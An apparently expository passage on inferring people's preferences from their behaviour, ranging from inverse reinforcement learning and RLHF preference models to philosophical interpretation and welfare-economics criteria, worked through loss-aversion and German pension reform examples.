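Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to explain routes like Alice's and Beth's, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the café. People gave the highest ratings to explanations that involved giving in to temptation or avoiding it. This shows that the program's inferences are much like people's, but both may rest on the same assumption. The program treats the undivided values, 10 and 20, as what Alice wants, and the division by delay as something that interferes. If we put the division into her reward instead, she follows the same route and is correct to pick the donut when it is worth 10 to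 her and the meal 5. The program did not compare these two accounts, because Evans and colleagues had already chosen the error model.

Later work has made clearer how much depends on such choices. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that any method for inferring rewards needs a model of how behaviour depends on them. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically generally reveals too little about their reward to determine what would be best for them to do. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still learning to choose well, and whose average shortfall from the best choices shrinks towards zero. In general, an observer can find out only which action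 she most prefers in each situation, not how she ranks the others.

With stronger assumptions, one can infer more from behaviour. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), van der Laan and colleagues showed that one can recover the reward exactly if one already knows a way of acting that earns an average reward of zero in every situation. However, this assumption requires some prior knowledge of the reward.

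A common assumption is that people choose better options more often, but not always. If one option is better than another by an amount D, the chance of choosing it is

1 / (1 + e^(−c·D))

where c measures how reliably the person chooses what she prefers. With D at 1, she picks the better option 73 percent of the time if c is 1, but only 55 percent if c is 0.2. Companies use a model like this to train chatbots on people's choices between pairs of answers. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes lowering c in contexts where biases are likely to distort people's judgment, so that their choices there count for less. This could improve the training, but someone must first decide which contexts those are. If people tend to pick longer answers, for example, the data don't show whether they like detail or mistake length for quality.

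Realistic models can also predict behaviour better. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) had 52 people cross a simulated road and 47 overtake cars on a simulated highway. The standard method assumes that people take all future consequences into account. Kim and colleagues instead assumed that people look a limited number of steps ahead, and that the number depends on the situation. Their method correctly predicted 65 percent of actions in the road-crossing task and 72 percent in the overtaking task, compared with 55 and 63 percent for the standard method.

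Two measures based on how far ahead people seemed to look were also related to questionnaire answers, one to anxiety and the other to a form of impulsivity, which is some evidence that the model describes something real about how people plan. But as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, citing Armstrong and Mindermann, different combinations of reward and planning can produce the same behaviour. Someone who steps into the road without looking far ahead may be planning badly, or may care little about what happens ten steps later.

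### The best a limited mind can do

One could assume that people choose as well as their limited time, memory and attention allow, instead of listing their biases. Researchers call versions of this idea bounded optimality or resource rationality. On this view, a good planner weighs the benefits of thinking against the time and effort it takes.

Suppose Clara cares only about money and effort, and would give up 30 to avoid the effort of working out what a bet is worth. The toss is worth 25 on average, so a rule of refusing all bets with large losses serves her better than doing the sum, and refusing would be optimal for a mind like hers. But a friend who has already done the sum can spare her the effort and tell her to take the bet. Whether her refusal counts as a bias depends on whether we compare it with the best choice available or with the best choice she could have found by herself. Psychologists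 can measure how hard she finds arithmetic, but they can't work out from that which comparison to use.

Researchers also need independent evidence of the limits. If they could assume any limits they liked, they could call every policy optimal. Clara's refusal, for example, would be optimal if her brain could only refuse. With independent evidence, they can test some explanations. If Clara still refuses after her friend has explained the sum, the effort of doing it herself no longer explains her choice. She may dislike losing, or she may be following a habit that used to save her effort, but researchers can't tell which just by assuming that she does her best.

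A related suggestion is that people's biases were optimal for their ancestors. Someone with just enough food for the winter would be foolish to bet most of it on a coin flip, even at good odds. Perhaps natural selection gave people a rule that suited such situations, and Clara now applies it to pocket money. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that it seems extremely difficult to reconstruct people's planners in this way. They add that the approach assumes people have roughly the same goals as evolution, and people certainly don't. By evolution's standard, a couple who use contraception so that they can travel are making a mistake.

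### Treating people as largely rational

Long before computer scientists took up the problem, the philosophers Donald Davidson, David Lewis and Daniel Dennett argued, in different versions, that nobody can attribute beliefs and desires to a person without treating that person as largely rational. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means.

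Lewis's most relevant principles here are Rationalization and Charity. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Under the Principle of Charity, an interpreter should take Karl to believe and desire what he ought to, allowing for differences in his evidence and upbringing. Karl may have learned to like raw eel, for instance. Lewis expects the objection that what Karl ought to desire is only the interpreter's opinion, and replies that it would be no better to use an opinion the interpreter doesn't hold.

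These principles exclude the absurd accounts of Clara. A creature with no goals has no reason to refuse the toss, and the perfect minimiser has every reason to accept it, so both accounts violate the Rationalization Principle. The perfect maximiser has a reason to refuse, but charity counts against this account because wanting only to do whatever one does would be bizarre.

The principles are less helpful for the other two accounts. The Rationalization Principle favours the preference model, in which Clara has a good reason to refuse. But it requires only that people mostly make sense, so it leaves room for an occasional bias. Charity depends on who is interpreting her. Someone who also hates losing will find it natural that she wants to avoid the dread, while a professional gambler may find it more charitable to say that she wants money and has made a mistake. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson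 argue more generally, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, that three interpreters with different desires, beliefs and evidence will interpret the same person differently.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also argue that treating someone as perfectly rational would not be enough. In the decision theory that Lewis and Davidson relied on, choices reflect the product of how likely a person thinks something is and how much she wants it. An interpreter who knows only the product often can't separate the two. Suppose Karla can imagine that she has a successful career and it snows in London, or that she has a successful career and it snows in Copenhagen. All her choices together may not reveal which she thinks is more likely. Other theories do fix people's beliefs, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that these require either more consistency than anyone has or an interpreter who already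 knows something about the person's mind.

The two models of loss aversion imply different answers about whether Clara should take the bet, so the choice between them matters. Davidson thought that some leftover ambiguity was harmless, like the choice between Fahrenheit and Centigrade, which doesn't affect whether someone should wear a coat.

Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* argues that critics have misunderstood Lewis, whose wording makes interpretation sound evaluative because the interpreter has to ask what Karl ought to desire. Lewis thought that everyday psychology contains a standard of "near-enough" rationality, which allows for many mistakes. In a 1993 letter, he wrote that everyday psychology first distinguishes between more and less rational, a distinction he called "descriptive!", and then predicts that people will be moderately rational. An interpreter who uses this standard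 makes what Nagel calls a characterising judgment. She can say that Karl's desires give him good reasons to raise his arm without approving of Karl, his desires or the standard.

An interpreter can even use their own values to infer another person's preferences without making a value judgment about that person. A host who likes salt may guess that her guests do too. Her taste is evidence about theirs because people are alike in many ways, though she can be wrong. An interpreter can use charity in the same way, as a guide to what people like Karl probably want.

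Guessing other people's preferences from your own works as long as there is a fact to get right. A host who guesses how much salt her guests like can check by seeing who reaches for it. If Clara dreads losing a bet, understands the bet, says what she feels and has no hidden motives, a cautious person and a gambler can agree about all of this and still disagree about whether her dread is part of what she wants or a fault in how she pursues it. If each then interprets her charitably and reaches the answer that matches his own attitude to losing, he is no longer using that attitude as evidence about Clara but as the standard by which he judges her.

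## Making the judgment explicit in welfare analysis

The gambler and the cautious person may never agree about Clara's dread of losing, but a government considering a tax on betting still needs advice. Some economists accept that no further fact will settle such disputes, and try to state which judgments their advice depends on.

### Three principles that can conflict

The economists Guilhem Lecouteux and Ivan Mitrouchev start with the features of an option that influence a choice. In their example, a voter is considering a politician called Smith, who has a centrist programme and a team that artificially increases his visibility on social media. Both affect the vote, but the economist studying it considers the visibility irrelevant. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev call the influences an economist considers irrelevant the "context" of a choice. They stress that the economist decides what is relevant,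 and that the voter might disagree. For instance, the economist may think that Smith's manipulation should count against him, while the voter regards it as normal campaigning.

They then set out three principles for getting from choices to welfare:

- **Normative individualism:** a person's welfare has to be based on their own choices. One option can be better for them than another only if they would choose it in at least one context, and it must be better if they would choose it in every context.
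- **Normative context-independence:** whatever is better for a person in one context is better for them in all contexts.
- **Consumer sovereignty:** whatever a person chooses in a context is better for them in that context.

If Joe takes fruit no matter where the canteen puts the cake, all three principles imply that fruit is better for him. But suppose he takes cake when it is at the front and fruit when the cake is at the back. Consumer sovereignty implies that cake is better for him in the first case and fruit in the second. Context-independence implies that the same food is better for him in both, so one of his choices is a mistake. An economist can't accept both principles. Normative individualism doesn't help her choose between them, because Joe picks each food in some context.

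She could keep context-independence and let the majority of contexts decide, as if they were voters. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev point out that this leads to the same paradoxes as voting. Suppose Joe's rankings are:

- at breakfast: cake, fruit, yoghurt
- at lunch: fruit, yoghurt, cake
- at dinner: yoghurt, cake, fruit

Cake beats fruit at two meals out of three, fruit beats yoghurt at two, and yoghurt beats cake at two, so majority rule gives no consistent ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, a voting method must let one voter decide everything if it always produces a consistent ranking, follows the voters when they are unanimous, and compares two options using only the voters' rankings of those two. In Joe's case, letting one voter decide would mean choosing one meal as the time when he judges best.

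### Knowing what influences you

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev would keep normative individualism but replace consumer sovereignty with a weaker principle they call consumer autonomy. Under it, an economist may treat a choice as showing what is better for someone only if that person knows about every contextual influence on it. The voter doesn't know that Smith's visibility is swaying him, so his vote doesn't meet this condition. The remedy is to tell him about this influence and let him decide again, instead of guessing how he would have voted without it.

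Lecouteux and Mitrouchev add that a person must accept an influence on her choice as well as know about it. A smoker may know that the sight of a packet makes her want a cigarette and still wish it didn't. To find out whether a person accepts an influence, they would have her consider the same choice from several contexts, without deciding beforehand that one of them is right.

This principle is useful when the influence is hidden, such as a scent that a supermarket releases to change its customers' mood. It is less useful for the three patterns. Clara knows that she dreads losing and accepts it, so she satisfies the principle. Joe may accept the cake's influence on him at the counter and reject it in front of the mirror, and the principle doesn't determine which attitude counts.

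### Ranking only what people never reverse

Another response to conflicting choices is to draw fewer conclusions from them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) do this in *Beyond Revealed Preference* with the criterion mentioned earlier, which ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available.

Suppose one student behaves like both groups in the mug experiment. When she chooses between a mug and money, she takes any sum above $3.12. When she has the mug, she sells it only for more than $7.12. The mug is then better for her than $3 and worse than $8, but the mug and $5 are unranked because she takes the money in one situation and keeps the mug in the other. If her two values were only ten cents apart, few sums would be unranked. Bernheim and Rangel prove that, in general, their ranking approaches the standard one as inconsistencies become smaller.

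They also prove that the ranking never runs in a circle, even when a person's choices do. Herb picks Fiat shares over Renault, Renault over Volkswagen, and Volkswagen over Fiat. If the ranking followed all three choices, each share would rank below another, so he could not choose any of them when offered all three. But he will choose one. If he takes Fiat, he has chosen it with Volkswagen available, so Volkswagen does not rank above Fiat. Fiat still ranks above Renault and Renault above Volkswagen, but neither Fiat nor Volkswagen ranks above the other.

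This ranking can leave a great deal undecided, but any other ranking that never overrules a choice leaves at least as much. Someone might take strawberry jam whenever there is only one other flavour, but leave with nothing when there are thirty. One could say that leaving with nothing is best for him when there are thirty, because he chose it, or that the strawberry jam is best, because he picks it over every other option when the decision is simpler. Bernheim and Rangel accept both answers as possible.

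Using this ranking still requires some judgments. As with Norman's lunch orders, the economist has to separate the options from the circumstances of choosing. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking what would change if a planner chose on the person's behalf. If the planner chose the same red car, it would still be red, so colour is part of the option. But it would no longer be true that the person chose it today, so the time of choosing is a circumstance. They accept that other economists may draw the line elsewhere.

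An analyst also needs a reason to follow people's choices at all. One reason is the view that people's lives are their own, which is plainly a value judgment. Bernheim also suggests that there may be no better guide to a person's well-being than their choices, and that a society that respects choices may serve its members better than one that second-guesses them. Both suggestions are partly factual claims, though they are hard to test.

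These reasons matter most for choices that never vary. If Clara refuses the coin toss no matter how it is described, refusing ranks above accepting, just as it does in the preference model. An economist who thinks her loss aversion is an error can't stay neutral by using this ranking. He would need a reason to leave her refusals out.

### Deciding which choices to leave out

Economists can reduce the number of conflicts between choices by excluding some choices from the analysis. Bernheim and Rangel would leave out "suspect" choices, in which the person misunderstood what was on offer (the characterization failure discussed earlier). For example, someone picks x after hearing the options described, but y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark for him to read that part, his first choice is the better guide. Excluding the second requires hardly any value judgment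 beyond the view that people should get what they would choose if they understood the options.

Other exclusions are less clear. Bernheim and Rangel would let economists call a choice provisionally suspect if reasonable people tend to agree that its circumstances make it hard to take in information. Anyone who disagrees can put the choice back into the analysis and see whether the conclusion changes. Bernheim and Rangel also ask economists to state such judgments explicitly and, where possible, to justify them with objective criteria. This is good practice, but reasonable people will not always agree about what makes a choice suspect.

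Ada understands both of her choices, so neither is suspect for this reason. Asking her in advance which should count would only produce another choice made in advance. Bernheim and Rangel add that if her answer conflicted with what she does on the day, one could ask which of those should count, and so on without end.

They also consider counting only choices made from a single coherent point of view. Suppose Ada has a sum of money to spend over several weeks. She could commit to a complete plan at once or decide week by week. If economists count only complete commitments, the best plan is the one she would commit to in the first week, because that is the only time she can choose between plans that differ in first-week spending. By the second week she has already spent the first week's money, so no later choice can contradict the first one.

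The result differs slightly from the error model because Ada's first-week plan still gives that week extra weight. By this standard, her extra concern for the present is legitimate in the first week and a mistake in every later week. That is hard to defend as a view about what is good for her, though it makes little difference if the first period is very short. Bernheim and Rangel also admit that they have no general definition of a coherent point of view, since any choice is coherent by itself.

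Glenn Harrison and Don Ross offer a more practical way to decide which choices to trust. They measure people's attitudes to risk with simple gambles in a laboratory, then use the results to judge the same people's choices of insurance or investments. They acknowledge that an adviser who uses this method is assuming the laboratory choices are the better guide. In their account, the adviser's client has asked for help. That makes it easier to justify overruling some of the client's choices, but a government that taxes cigarettes can't rely on the same kind of consent.

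### Opportunity instead of welfare

Sugden's opportunity criterion, which he proposed in 2004, does not require an economist to measure welfare. He judges institutions by what they allow people to choose, whatever they then do with the opportunity. On this view, a canteen that sells cake and fruit gives Joe more opportunity than one that sells only fruit, even if he wishes every morning that he wouldn't eat cake at lunch. Sugden thinks of Joe as someone who takes responsibility for his past, present and future actions, including those he does not currently approve of. The economist therefore doesn't have to find out whether Joe's morning wish or his lunchtime choice reflects what he really wants.

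Sugden thinks the economist's job is to look for rules that everyone has reason to accept, and that markets are a good example because they let people make any trade both sides want. Suppose Herb pays three euros for a series of swaps that leaves him with the shares he started with. He has had three opportunities to trade and taken them all, so Sugden's criterion gives nobody a reason to protect him from his own preferences.

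This avoids having to call anyone's choice a bias, but it leaves out something many people care about. A smoker who wants to quit might be glad if the shop near her house stopped selling cigarettes, even though she would have fewer opportunities. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev also object that the criterion does not clearly distinguish a baker who displays her nicest cakes from a supermarket that uses scent to manipulate its customers. In both shops, people can buy the same things as before. Sugden could support rules against deception, but someone would have to decide what counts as deception.

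That may be easier than deciding what Joe really wants. However, someone who cares about Joe's health wants to know whether his life is going well, and they can't learn that from information about his opportunities. Sugden would say that public institutions should not try to decide this for Joe, and that position is a value judgment about what institutions are for.

### Calculating the result under both labels

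An economist who does want to measure welfare can calculate it twice. Reck and Seibold do this with their welfare formula from the first section, u(x) + y + π·v(x, r), setting π to 0 for a bias and to 1 for a preference.

Suppose x units of a good are worth u(x) = 10x − x²/2 to a person, and each unit costs 6. Her reference point is 7 units, perhaps because a standard pack holds that many, and each unit she falls short of 7 feels like a loss of 2. We leave out her income because it is the same throughout.

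1. **How much she buys.** One more unit is worth 10 − x to her, plus 2 for the loss it avoids. She buys until 12 − x equals the price of 6, so she buys 6 units.
2. **Her welfare.** The good is worth 60 − 18 = 42 and costs 36, which leaves 6. She is one unit short of her reference point, so she also feels a loss of 2. Her welfare is 6 if π is 0 and 4 if π is 1.
3. **A lower reference point.** If the standard pack shrinks to 5, she buys 5 units. A sixth would be worth less than it costs, but she doesn't want to fall below 5. The good is worth 37.5 and costs 30, and there is no loss, so her welfare is 7.5 either way.
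4. **A tax.** Suppose the reference point stays at 7 and the government adds a tax of 2, then returns the money as a fixed payment. She now buys 4 units, because 12 − 4 equals the new price of 8. They are worth 32. After the refund they cost her 24, leaving 8. But she is 3 units short of her reference point, which feels like a loss of 6. Her welfare is 8 if π is 0 and 2 if π is 1.

| | Units bought | Welfare if loss aversion is a bias | Welfare if it is a preference |
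|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| Reference point lowered to 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Tax of 2, refunded | 4 | 8 | 2 |

The smaller pack helps her whether we call loss aversion a bias or a preference. Without loss aversion she would buy only 4 units, so if it is a bias, the smaller pack helps by bringing her closer to 4. If it is a preference, the pack helps because it spares her a loss. The tax also discourages her from buying too much, but she still feels the loss, so whether the tax helps her depends on π.

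Reck and Seibold show that this holds more widely. If each further unit of loss feels as bad as the one before, π can affect how good or bad a small change in the reference point is for a person, but not whether it is good or bad. That depends on whether comparing the good with the reference point makes her want more or less of it, which researchers can learn from her behaviour. But π can change whether a tax or subsidy is good or bad.

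According to Reck and Seibold, Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would count a policy as an improvement here only if it is better under both values of π. The smaller pack meets this criterion, but the tax does not. Reck and Seibold's method also gives the size of the welfare change, which an economist who abstained from the judgment would miss. The tax changes the person's welfare by 2 − 4π, a gain of 2 if her loss aversion is a bias and a loss of 2 if it is a preference. An official who found the two labels equally plausible would have no reason to introduce the tax.

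### When the label decides the policy

Goldin and Reck (2022), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, found that within a broad class of models, one can't work out the best default without deciding whether people's tendency to stick with a default reflects a preference or a mistake.

Suppose ten employees are joining a pension scheme. A contribution of 5 percent is best for six of them and 10 percent for the other four, and anyone with the wrong rate loses 200. They all act as though changing the default would cost them 300. If the default is 5 percent, nobody changes it, and the four employees with the wrong rate lose 800 in total.

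The employer could instead set a default so bad that everyone rejects it and picks a rate. If the cost of 300 is real, for example because people hate dealing with pensions, the bad default costs them 3,000 in total and the 5 percent default is better. If the 300 only describes how people behave and choosing is no burden to them, forcing them to choose costs nothing and everyone gets the right rate.

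Goldin and Reck reach the same two recommendations. The best policy tends towards either having as few people as possible leave the default or making everyone choose. They add that it matters whether people choose well when they have to. If five of the ten employees picked the wrong rate, they would lose 1,000, and the 5 percent default would be better under both labels.

The same issue arises whenever economists explain puzzling behaviour by adding a cost to their model. In *Rationalizations and mistakes*, Goldin and Reck (2018) give the examples of people staying in the same health insurance plan and not claiming benefits. The added cost may be something people really suffer or just a convenient way to describe what they do.

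### Two pension reforms in Germany

Reck and Seibold's study of German pensions includes one reform of each kind. The first raises the normal retirement age from 65 to 66, which changes the reference point. The second increases the bonus for working past the normal age from 6 percent of the pension per year to about 10.4 percent, which changes the price of retiring early. Reck and Seibold chose these figures so that both reforms would delay retirement by the same amount, about four and a half months on average.

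They estimated the strength of loss aversion from how many people retire exactly at the normal age, then simulated both reforms for workers born in 1946. These are the effects per worker in euros, rounded to the nearest hundred:

| | Normal age raised to 66 | Larger bonus for late retirement |
|---|---|---|
| Public finances | +10,000 | −1,700 |
| Workers, if loss aversion is a bias | −2,400 | +9,900 |
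| Workers, if it is a preference | −1,300 | +1,200 |
| Total, if it is a bias | +7,600 | +8,200 |
| Total, if it is a preference | +8,700 | −500 |

A government that accepts these totals can raise the age without deciding whether workers' reluctance to retire late is a bias, but it has to decide that to justify the bonus.

However, the higher age makes the workers themselves worse off under both labels, because the reform also cuts their pensions by making them wait until 66 for the full amount. In Reck and Seibold's *Supplemental Appendix for "The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence"*, a version without the cut leaves workers better off by about 1,300 euros if loss aversion is a bias and 2,400 if it is a preference. The totals are the same with or without the cut, because it only moves money from workers to the state. Calling the reform an improvement on the basis of the total requires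 counting a euro of public money as equal to a euro for a retiree. That is a separate value judgment, and it would remain even if everyone agreed about π.

The results also depend on what people are afraid of losing. The main estimates count only lost leisure. But about 13 percent of the extra retirements at that age seem to come from people who would otherwise have retired earlier, perhaps because they also fear having less money than a normal pensioner. When Reck and Seibold allow for this, the total gain from the higher age is still about 7,600 euros if loss aversion is a bias, but falls to 2,700 if it is a preference.

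If many more people felt this way about money, raising the age would eventually do more harm than good, so the published paper limits its claim to modest increases near the present age. Better evidence about when people would otherwise have retired could show how far the age should rise. Such evidence could also change the estimated gains and losses from the larger bonus, but an official would still have to decide whether the workers' sense of loss should count.
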